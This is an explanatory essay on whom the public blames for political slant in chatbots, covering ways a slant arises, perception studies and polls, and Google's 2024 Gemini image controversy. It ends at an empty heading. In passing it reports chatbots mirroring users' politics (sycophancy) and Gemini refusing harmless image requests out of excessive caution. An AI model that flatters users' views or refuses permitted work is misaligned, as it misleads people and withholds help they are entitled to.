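# Whom the public holds responsible for political slant in chatbots

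## What could explain a political slant in a chatbot's answers?

A chatbot has a political slant when its answers systematically favour one political side. Critics have accused several well-known chatbots of this, and the best-known disputes concern images Google's Gemini produced in 2024 and the political outputs of xAI's Grok. In 2026 the Washington Post tested a range of models on political questions written by researchers. According to *AI politically biased* in Jewish World Review, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini mostly gave both sides.

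A reader who notices a slanted answer may explain it in one of three ways. Psychologists use the term "attribution" for an explanation of why something happened and who or what caused it. The design explanation is that the developer (the company that trains and releases the model) wanted the slant and built it in. The data explanation is that the model absorbed the slant from its training text without anyone intending it. The own-view explanation is that the model itself holds the political opinion it expresses. A reader can also deny that the model has a slant, on the grounds that the answer is correct or that the person complaining is the biased one. How plausible each of these views is depends on how companies build chatbots, particularly on where in the process people make decisions.

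### Where people make choices in building a chatbot

Choices that could produce a slant begin before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and try to improve the spread of topics and sources. Someone has to decide what counts as harmful and which sources are missing.

In pretraining, the model then learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across this very large collection, picking up facts, styles and associations. Nobody chooses what it learns from a particular page. After pretraining, the model does not yet behave like an assistant. If asked for the capital of France, it will probably continue with another question, such as what the capital of Germany is (Timoneda 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*).

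Post-training turns a language model into a chatbot that answers people. The developer first trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, usually four to nine, and human raters rank them. The developer then trains the model to give answers like those ranked highly. This process leaves a lot of room for political judgement. Someone must decide whether a question is settled or open to dispute, which viewpoints the chatbot should present, and what it should do when a user pushes back. Developers write rules for these decisions (OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec", Anthropic a "constitution"), but raters also apply their own judgement, and Timoneda calls their sense of what makes a better answer highly subjective.

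Once the model is in use, the developer can still steer it with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes that most platforms keep these prompts private and instruct their models to conceal them. It also notes that the prompts outsiders have extracted contain statements about identity and values as well as style. A system prompt is the most direct way to give a chatbot a political preference, though models do not always follow their instructions.

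Many chatbots also search the web and summarise what they find, so a slant can come from the search results. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability labels for news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots in 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembles a local news outlet, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The publishers of these sites chose the slant, and the developers connected their chatbots to a search engine without screening the sites out.

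Users also influence a chatbot's slant. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so models learn to agree with what users appear to believe. When Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with randomly assigned political identities, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every kind of user on abortion. ChatGPT can also carry details from one conversation into the next. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of how this affects election answers, in which Princeton researchers had 160 Americans ask the same questions in their own accounts with the memory feature on and then off. Two people judging a chatbot's politics may therefore have seen different answers.

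### The three explanations

Explaining a slant as deliberate design assumes that someone wanted it. Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots being weaponized* quotes a critic who says AI should not be "a weapon used to advance a narrow political agenda". The article also cites OpenAI and Anthropic executives' ties to the Democratic Party, and Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump. Such ties are evidence of a possible motive, but they do not show that anyone acted on it. A company's staff could also share a political outlook without ever writing it into a rule.

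PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* gives the typical data explanation, in which software absorbs subtle opinions and language patterns from the millions of pages it reads. This would explain some otherwise puzzling cases. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its model Arya as built on conservative principles, yet The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones in a Washington Post test. The article also suggests that Grok leaned left more often than right because xAI trained it on the same data as its competitors, or on their outputs. A model trained on a competitor's outputs also inherits whatever the competitor's raters and rule-writers preferred, so a slant that comes from training data can still result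 from somebody's decision.

Researchers disagree about how much pretraining contributes. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical slant mostly to post-training, while *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that pretraining data may be the cause on certain issues.

The own-view explanation is harder to define because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have an opinion. If it means a position that stays the same however the question is asked, the evidence is mixed. In 2023, the AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* put 62 political questions to GPT-4, which declined to give an opinion on 52. When the prompt forced a multiple-choice answer, GPT-4 responded directly about 80% of the time. An earlier study had reported liberal opinions, but according to the post, the model mostly agreed with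 Republicans when a critic swapped the order in which the prompt mentioned Democrats and Republicans. Those models are now old. The more recent *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 issues and found a stable stance in 118 of the 216 combinations, a little over half.

Even a perfectly stable stance would have a cause. A reader can believe both that the model holds a view and that its developer trained the view into it, much as one can blame both a bigot and the bigot's teachers. In practice, the own-view explanation differs from the other two mainly in how far back the reader traces the cause of the slant.

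### Two ways to deny the slant

When a chatbot tells every user that humans are warming the climate, the answer suits one American party better than the other, but the obvious explanation for it is that it is true. In *Bias*, the philosopher Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. On that account, an answer that follows the evidence is unbiased even if it suits one party better.

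One way to test the defence is to check whether the chatbot treats like cases alike, for instance by making the same request on behalf of each party. A critical review of *Bias* points out that the cases have to be alike in relevant respects. For example, a judge who convicts only where the evidence is overwhelming treats defendants differently but is not biased. The review also distinguishes bias from error, such as that of a referee who misapplies a rule equally often to both teams. The test works well when the two requests differ only in a party's name, but badly when, say, one asks for a slogan in favour of deportations and the other for a slogan against them, because the parties disagree about whether those requests are morally alike.

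The other denial is that the bias is in the reader. Psychologists have long described a hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans on both sides to see the same coverage as biased against them, and *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) examines whether it extends to chatbots. The effect probably accounts for some complaints, but it does not fit all of the evidence. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers, which for Democrats is a bias towards their own side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to call ChatGPT biased against their party. That difference could reflect a real lean in the answers, or the attention that right-wing media had already given to "woke AI", a possibility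 the paper raises.

### Cause, intention, responsibility and blame

"The company did it" can mean at least four things: that the company's actions caused the slant, that it intended the slant, that it could have prevented it, or that it deserves blame. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern, 2018) defines intention and degree of blameworthiness separately from causation, and makes both depend on what the agent valued and how the agent believed the world works. Two developers could therefore release identical models but deserve different amounts of blame, because only one had reason to expect a slant.

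"Responsibility" can mean a duty that comes with a role, or being answerable for something that has happened, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) uses the second sense and treats responsibility as weaker than blame, because blame requires both responsibility for an outcome and a judgement that the outcome was bad. For example, a voter who likes a chatbot's slant can hold the company responsible for it and be grateful.

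The most useful account of how ordinary people get from an event to blame is the path model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*. It starts when a person notices that something has violated a norm, in this case the norm that a chatbot should be even-handed. The person then asks whether an agent, which can be an individual or a group, caused the violation. If there is no such agent, the person may be angry or worried but has nobody to blame. If there is one, the next question is whether the agent acted intentionally, and here the path splits:

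- If the act was intentional, the person considers the agent's reasons. Good reasons reduce blame and bad ones increase it.
- If it was unintentional, the person asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, which includes the capacity to foresee it. Blame follows only if both were present.

A company is clearly an agent, but it is doubtful that a model is one, because Malle and colleagues require an agent to be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) argues that an AI system can cause a wrong but is not a moral agent, though it concedes that people may blame the system anyway. Explaining a slant as the model's own view might therefore shift blame from the company to the model, or might leave the reader with nothing they can properly blame.

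The path model also shows why "developer choice" does not fully explain a slant. Ceren Budak, a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, says that companies' decisions while building AI tools can shape the values in them. Her statement is compatible with three quite different situations.

The first possible explanation is that the developer intended the slant, in which case blame depends on the developer's reasons. A company that wanted to offset skewed training text has a better excuse than one that wanted to help a party win.

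In the second case, staff saw the slant in testing and released the model anyway. They did not intend the slant, so the case belongs on the unintentional path, but they can hardly claim it was unforeseeable. People seem to react strongly to such knowledge. In the three experiments of *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants rated actors with relevant knowledge as more of a cause of the outcome than ignorant actors who did the same thing, even without bad intent.

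In the third case, nobody checked for a slant. This is a question of negligence. Under the path model, blame depends on whether the developer should have checked and could have found the slant by doing so. People's actual judgements may be cruder. In *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2009), only ratings of causal impact predicted blame, while foreseeability and controllability did not.

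Some direct evidence suggests that the model also applies to AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned its steps into yes-or-no questions and had 199 American mock jurors divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a deletion of business data. A party higher on the path received at least as much fault as a lower one in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers randomly shuffled the shares. The model's prediction that parties in the same position would receive similar shares was much less accurate. All the harms were unintentional and none involved politics, so applying the result to slant is an extrapolation.

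The order of the steps is also in dispute. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, argues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other in both directions. If that is right, someone who already distrusts a company may blame it first and infer its intention afterwards.

### One answer, four histories

For Gizmodo's *I Asked AI to Create a Pro-ICE Chant*, a reporter asked several chatbots to write a chant supporting ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. ChatGPT and Claude declined, while Google's and Meta's chatbots complied. When the reporter asked whether declining was a political stance, ChatGPT cited ethical guidelines. That reply was also generated text, so it may or may not describe what caused the refusal.

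A simpler, invented case makes the difficulty clearer. A user asks whether the government should deport more people who are in the country illegally. The chatbot's answer dwells on separated families and the cost of enforcement, and gives the case for deportation half a sentence. Here are four ways in which exactly that text could have come about:

1. A manager added a line to the system prompt telling the model to put humanitarian concerns first on immigration.
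2. Raters liked compassionate answers. Internal tests picked up the resulting lean, and the company released the model on schedule.
3. The pretraining text contained more writing against deportation than for it, and nobody tested the model on immigration.
4. The model had no lean of its own on the subject, but its web search returned an article from a partisan site that looks like a local newspaper.

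| History | Did anyone intend the slant? | Who could have prevented it? | What blame depends on in the path model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System prompt | Yes, the developer | The developer | The developer's reasons |
| 2. Raters | No, but the developer knew | The developer | Whether it had a duty to fix a slant it knew about |
| 3. Pretraining text | No | The developer, if it had tested | Whether it should have tested and could have foreseen the slant |
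| 4. Web search | Yes, the site's publisher | The publisher, or the developer by screening sources | The publisher's reasons, and the developer's duty to screen |

A believer in the own-view explanation could describe at least the second and third histories by saying that the model favours immigrants.

The reader sees only the text, which is the same in all four histories. Asking again with web search switched off might rule out the fourth. It would not separate the other three, which differ in what people at the company wanted and knew. The evidence for that is in internal documents and test results. Developers disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour, as Timoneda observes. Anyone who settles on one history must be relying on something besides the answer, such as the company's reputation or a general idea of how chatbots work.

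## Do people see a political slant in chatbots?

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of whether Americans notice a political slant in chatbots. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked 10,007 people to judge the answers, collecting 180,126 judgements. Respondents saw a left-wing lean in nearly all of the models. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, but many Democrats saw one too.

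### How a comparison becomes a score

Many of the questions offered a choice between two policies. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) quotes one on whether the United States should enact additional tariffs and another on whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it is. Others dealt with transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Earlier researchers had given models political quizzes, but Hall told Harrison that these don't resemble how people use chatbots. The team therefore also asked respondents for questions they would want to ask, and added some of them.

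According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, respondents compared answers side by side without seeing the models' names. They said whether they found an answer slanted and, if so, in which direction. The researchers then averaged the judgements for each model.

Suppose 100 people read a model's answer on the minimum wage, and 50 call it left-slanted, 40 unslanted and 10 right-slanted. If each left judgement counts as −1, each unslanted one as 0 and each right one as +1, the answer's average score is −0.4. A model's score is its average over all the questions, and a company's score is the average over its models. A score near zero can mean either that nearly everyone found the answers balanced or that about equal numbers saw a left slant and a right slant.

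According to Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture*, researchers have to compare models' answers with one another because a contested political question has no correct answer to measure them against. Comparison probably also makes readers more alert. An answer on the death penalty that never mentions victims' families can seem complete until one reads another answer that does. But if every model leaves out the same argument, comparing their answers won't reveal the omission.

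The researchers removed the names, so respondents could judge only the text, and someone who dislikes Elon Musk could not mark Grok down for that reason. But people normally know who made the chatbot they are using, and the scores don't measure how they judge it then. The researchers also didn't ask respondents where they thought the slant came from. Grimmer, quoted by Shibu, described the finding as one about how the models look to users "whatever the underlying reasons or motivations". A respondent who marked an answer as left-slanted may have favoured the design, data or own-view explanation, or may never have thought about the cause.

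### Which models, and on which topics

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison reports that OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Both Democrats and Republicans saw the second-strongest slant in xAI's models, even though xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output. The average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were so close to neutral that the difference from neutral could be due to chance.

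Respondents saw a left slant in the answers of o3, then a new OpenAI model, on 27 of the 30 topics. For Google's Gemini 2.5, they saw no slant on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three, according to Shibu. This difference is good evidence that people were responding to the text, because respondents who had decided beforehand that all AI is left-wing would have rated both models as similarly left-wing.

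The death penalty question shows that respondents were reacting to the values an answer emphasized, which they could notice without finding a factual error. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that executions rule out second chances and that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. They rated Gemini's answer as neutral and the one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted.

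Hall and his colleagues later repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that every major model except Gemini again scored as noticeably left-leaning, and that Grok now had the strongest left slant. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the design explanation, that a chatbot shares its owner's politics, because Grok's owner, Musk, has campaigned loudly against "woke" AI. But the respondents didn't know they were reading Grok, so they never had to reconcile its slant with Musk's views.

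### Are partisans just seeing bias against themselves?

Union members and managers may each read the same newspaper report on a pay dispute as favouring the other side, an example of the hostile media effect. Both groups may be sincere. One likely reason for the effect is that each group knows its own case well and notices what the reporter left out of it.

If chatbot users were doing only this, Democrats should have seen a right-wing slant. But in the first round of the study, Democrats saw a left slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, and Republicans saw one in the models of all eight.

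A weaker version of the effect fits the data. In the later round, Republicans saw more left-wing slant in each major model than Democrats did, and Democrats saw a left slant in only three of five. Party seems to have shifted people's judgements as the effect predicts, but not far enough for the two sides to see opposite slants. Independents also saw less slant than Republicans, which is some evidence that Republicans were overestimating it. But Republicans may also be better at spotting left-wing assumptions because they don't share them, while Democrats overlook them. The scores cannot show which explanation is right, because there is no agreed neutral text for checking each group's judgements.

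Ratings of quality followed a similar pattern. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted their own way higher than other respondents did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest. Hall takes this as a sign that people generally do not want a chatbot that echoes their politics. I am a little cautious about that conclusion, because liking an answer may make people reluctant to call it slanted.

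A hostile reaction to a news report may depend partly on knowing which outlet produced it, and the study removed the chatbots' names. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that Republicans, when asked about ChatGPT by name, were more likely than Democrats to call it biased against their party. The gap between the parties could therefore be wider for a familiar chatbot than for anonymous text.

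### Neutral answers and factual ones

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance and showed people the answers. Respondents saw less slant in these answers, rated them as better and were more likely to trust them. According to Polarization Research Lab, perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Under this instruction, a Google model's answer on the death penalty included an acknowledgment of uncertainty, strong arguments for both sides and a note that the states remain divided.

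The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so some of the improvement may come from a judicious tone, which a model could adopt while still favouring one side. A developer can easily add an instruction to answer neutrally to the system prompt, so a company that knows about the effect can hardly argue that it had no means of reducing the slant. The improvement doesn't show that the slant came from the system prompt, since an instruction can also offset a tendency the model learned in pretraining.

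Neutrality has a drawback when one side is right. Hall cites a reply from early 2024 in which Gemini declined to say whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Hall also warned, in an interview with Harrison, that people may perceive correct statements as slanted, and that even a just-the-facts tone might come across as bias.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not think this explains their main result. Most of their topics involved trade-offs between values, which facts alone cannot resolve, and Democrats, Republicans and independents saw slant on many of them. This argument is convincing for the death penalty but weaker for tariffs, where a model that reports the economic evidence will tend to sound critical of a policy that many Republicans now support. They planned further work on questions where the facts are clear, which would test the point directly.

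### What people say about AI in general

Respondents in the 2025 study looked for slant because the researchers asked them to. General polls about AI are a looser measure, since they record what people believe about chatbots from experience, hearsay or the news.

The Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,954 Americans in October 2025. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports that 12% trusted political information from AI chatbots most of the time or just about always, compared with 20% for social media and 37% for traditional media. More than half said they almost never trusted political information from chatbots.

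About one in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike trusted chatbots, whereas more than half of Democrats but only about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media. Trust in chatbots varied more by age than by party, from 17% of people under 30 to 6% of those aged 65 and over.

This is surprising if Republicans see chatbots as slanted against them. Perhaps most distrust of chatbots has nothing to do with politics. A chatbot that invents facts is a problem for everyone, and Shin's question did not ask for reasons. Or Republicans may suspect a slant but like the technology more, so that the two influences cancel out. Axios (2026) reports a Harris poll in which 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Many people also had little experience to judge from, since only about two in ten had got political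 information from a chatbot in the previous week.

The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), which surveyed 2,585 people in June 2026, comes closer to asking about slant. It reports that 57% of voters trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. But the question combines accuracy with bias, so someone who thinks chatbots are fair but make things up would give the same answer as someone who thinks they are accurate but partisan.

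The parties were close here too, with 39% of Republicans trusting AI on this question, compared with 34% of Democrats. These figures probably include people who trust AI only somewhat, although The Center Square describes everyone counted as trusting it "a great deal". With 57% of voters distrustful, hardly anyone would otherwise be left to trust AI somewhat.

A poll with the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, did ask about bias separately. According to *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, about half of voters believed that AI tools are biased, and 40% of that half thought the bias was liberal. So roughly one voter in five believed that AI has a liberal bias, far fewer than the 2025 study might suggest. The two results are compatible. People can recognise a slant when they compare two answers on abortion or tariffs without having formed a general belief about AI, and only 9% of the voters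 polled had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a voting decision.

In the same poll, 59% of voters who already used AI for political information trusted what they got, while trust was much lower among other voters. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, also quotes interviews in which chatbot users expressed general trust. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who distrust chatbots may avoid them.

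None of these polls shows how the public ranks particular chatbots for slant. YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) compares them by name, but on preference, accuracy and personal impact rather than slant. It would be useful to know whether people see Grok as left-leaning, as the anonymous raters did, or right-leaning, as Musk's reputation would suggest.

### Does the perceived slant match the measured one?

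In June 2026, The Washington Post tested chatbots for slant without relying on readers' impressions. It classified each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The table compares the Post's figures, as reported by The Decoder, with the perceived slant of the same companies' models in the first round of the 2025 study.

| Company | Perceived slant, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, 2026 |
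|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Left, the strongest of eight companies | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | 70% |
| Anthropic | Left, in the middle of the range | 43% |
| xAI | Left, the second strongest | 40% |
| Google | Close to neutral, the weakest | 7% |

The two measures agree about OpenAI and Google but not about DeepSeek or xAI. They were taken a year apart, using different questions, and all the models had changed in between. The Post's percentages are consistent with a list of 30 questions, so a single answer could move a model's figure by more than three points.

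The Post's instructions also affected its results. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, and not to give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication with two of the models, which produced results similar to the original under the same instructions. Without the word limit, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34%.

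The replication then dropped questions where few of a party's own voters support the position attributed to that party, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. That left GPT-5.5 at 15.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 38% under the Post's instructions to zero.

A chatbot can present both sides of an issue and still favour one. When the replication scored the remaining answers for any preference, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's leaned left to some degree, as did 29.5% of Claude's. Most of these answers still gave right-leaning arguments real consideration. Many human readers may be picking up this kind of slant, which a count of one-sided answers would miss.

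AI models did the scoring in the replication, so it is weaker evidence of what people perceive. The models agreed with the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases, but Hall reports that AI ratings of political bias often diverge from people's. For example, eWeek's *Anthropic* describes an automated test by Anthropic that gave Grok 4 a score of 96% for even-handedness, while Hall's respondents judged Grok the most left-slanted of the major models that year.

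Grok's slant may have changed since 2025, so readers today might not rate it as they did then. In October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reported on a test by the research studio Convovo, which made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. However, choosing a candidate is a different task from discussing a policy, and Convovo used the interface for software developers, which OpenAI says does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

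The slant a person sees also depends on what information the chatbot has about them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models all leaned left by default on three tests, but their answers shifted a great deal when the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican. A conservative whose chatbot has information about their politics might therefore see less of a left slant than the respondents who read default answers.

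In ordinary use the shift seems to be small. The Princeton audit found that turning on ChatGPT's memory feature moved its answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. CITP Blog reports that ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The partisan differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed. A user who sees only one version of an answer would have little chance of noticing these differences.

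## How was Google's Gemini image episode of 2024 explained?

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers and as American Founding Fathers. Google switched off Gemini's ability to draw people within days of the first complaints. Many American conservatives saw a left-wing view of race in the pictures, though the pictures did not express any party's position on a policy. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, this episode was the first to bring political bias in generative AI to public attention. The case is unusually informative because Google publicly explained what had gone wrong and conceded part of what its critics alleged.

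### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February. The dispute began less than three weeks later, when a post on X showed the images Gemini produced when asked for Australian, American, British and German women. 9to5Google reported that all four prompts produced women with darker skin. The pictures were surprising but not wrong, since such women live in all four countries.

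The historical pictures were harder to defend. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) reports that when asked for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America", Gemini returned a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Other users posted Gemini's pictures of popes, Vikings and German soldiers of 1943.

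Users also found that Gemini refused requests for pictures of white people. Fox News Digital asked several times for a picture of a white person, and each time Gemini replied that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes", according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. But a Washington Post reporter got pictures of white people by asking for a teacher, an engineer and a handsome man, among others. None of those prompts mentioned race, so perhaps the word "white" triggered the refusals.

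*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist" on 21 February. Google replied that showing a wide range of people was generally good but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next day, Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people, and the New York Post ran one of Gemini's pictures on its front page.

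### What Google admitted

On 23 February 2024, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, which named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing harmless prompts.

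In this account, Google admitted that it deliberately chose to show people of several ethnicities to users who asked for football players or for a person walking a dog. When Raghavan wrote "This wasn't what we intended", he meant the inaccurate historical pictures and the refusals. The path model of blame would therefore class the Nazi pictures as unintentional, and blame would depend on whether Google should have foreseen them and could have done so. It would be hard to argue that Google couldn't, since a request for a picture of a historical figure is not unusual.

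Raghavan's account of the refusals is weaker. He didn't explain why a generally cautious model would refuse to draw white people in particular. He wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to draw "any particular group", which nearly concedes that it had. He blamed "our tuning" for the wrong pictures, but for the refusals he wrote that "the model became" too cautious, which leaves out Google's role in training it.

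He did not describe the tuning, or say who approved it or how Google tested it. A report carried by the television station WSVN called his account a "partial explanation". Google also had a financial reason to present the episode as a mistake. The dispute set off a $90 billion selloff in its parent company's shares, according to *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

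By the following week the dispute had spread to Gemini's text. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reports that when Gemini was asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it answered that it was difficult to say. On 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a note to staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". Albergotti (2024) published the note in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. By acknowledging bias, Pichai went further than Raghavan, who had called the pictures inaccurate, offensive and embarrassing.

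Pichai gave no cause in his note, but he listed remedies, including structural changes, better launch processes and more rigorous testing. These suggest he thought Google's procedures had failed. He also promised "updated product guidelines", which could mean Google was changing what it wanted Gemini to show.

### How hidden rewriting works

Neither Raghavan nor Pichai mentioned prompt rewriting, which several outside observers suspected was the cause. In prompt rewriting, software changes the user's request before the image model receives it. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post an example of how it might have worked:

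1. The user types "portrait of a chef".
2. Software adds a term, perhaps at random, and the prompt becomes "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous".
3. The image model draws an Indigenous chef.
4. The user sees the picture but not the added words.

The result is unobjectionable when the user asks for a chef. If the user asks for a Founding Father, the same steps produce a request for an Indigenous Founding Father, and the image model draws one. The error comes from a rule that somebody at the company wrote, possibly while considering only requests like the one for a chef. It can occur without skewed training pictures or any opinion held by the model.

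The evidence that Gemini worked this way is good but incomplete. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that OpenAI began inserting hidden terms such as "Black" and "female" into image prompts in July 2022, and says Gemini seemed to do something similar. *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, from the newsletter Platformer, treats Gemini's prompt rewriting as fact and advertises an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on why Gemini did it.

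The most detailed description comes from unnamed insiders quoted in *Google's Culture of Fear* by Mike Solana, a fierce critic of Google's diversity policies. According to Solana, Gemini sent image requests to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite them. "Show me an auto mechanic" would become a set of requests for, say, an Asian mechanic laughing and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. Mitchell also suggested that Google may have ranked finished pictures by skin tone and displayed those with darker skin first.

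Prompt rewriting can have an ordinary purpose. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* documents a tool that adds detail to prompts to improve the pictures and is switched on by default in several later image models. The political significance of rewriting depends on the instruction the rewriter follows.

*Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers anecdotal evidence that a careless instruction is enough to cause this kind of error. The researchers built an imitation of Gemini's system around an instruction that had allegedly leaked from OpenAI, to "diversify depictions of ALL images with people", and report that historical prompts gave results like Gemini's. The instruction made no exception for historical images, which is the fault Raghavan described.

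Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how asking for diversity affected historical accuracy in two other image models, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They requested pictures of people who took part in historical events, with and without an added phrase asking for diversity. Software checked which of seven racial groups appeared in each picture. DALL-E 3 correctly included or left out 65% of the groups when the prompt was plain, and under 57% when it asked for diversity. Adding relevant facts from Wikipedia to the diversity prompts raised the figure to about 69%. So a developer could ask for diversity without losing historical accuracy, although the researchers published this method only after the Gemini episode.

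### The case for ideology

Musk posted a cartoon showing two paths AI could take. The path labelled "Maximum truth-seeking" had the logo of his company, xAI, beside it, and the path labelled "Woke Racist" had the logos of OpenAI and Gemini. He had a commercial interest in portraying his competitors this way, but other critics made a more careful case.

Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) argues that the behaviour was "deliberately engineered", because an unguided process that had learned what Nazi uniforms looked like would not also learn that the men wearing them looked African. This is a good argument against the explanation that the training data alone was responsible, and Google's own account supports it. The argument shows that someone intervened, but not that anyone wanted this result.

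Pirate Wires' *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic* reports that Gemini diversified historically white settings but not traditionally non-white ones. A company that only wanted variety would presumably have diversified both. The refusals fit this pattern, and neither bad luck nor an innocent wish for variety explains them well. But the evidence comes from informal queries by users, who tended to share striking results. The pause prevented a systematic test and forced Wan and colleagues to leave Gemini out of their experiment.

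Some explanations focused on Google's culture. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees trace the pictures to a company that put diversity ahead of excellence. Solana's sources described staff who were afraid to object. On this view, an image of a Black Nazi could appear without anyone planning it, because colleagues who shared an outlook could build a correction that worked in only one direction, and those who noticed the absurd results would keep quiet.

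I find this version much more plausible than deliberate falsification of history, which would have served no obvious progressive purpose. The Verge, cited by Ars Technica, observed that some of the pictures effectively erased the history of racial and gender discrimination. But the testimony comes from people with grievances who spoke to sympathetic outlets, and even Solana concluded that ideology was a symptom of the larger problem that nobody was in charge.

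Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* notes that Meta's image tool also drew criticism for showing racially diverse Founding Fathers. A shared outlook could explain this, but so could the two companies' shared fear of bad publicity. In Stratechery, the analyst Ben Thompson at first accused Google of being timid. A company afraid of looking racist would install the same correction as one that sincerely believed in diversity.

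### The case for a clumsy correction

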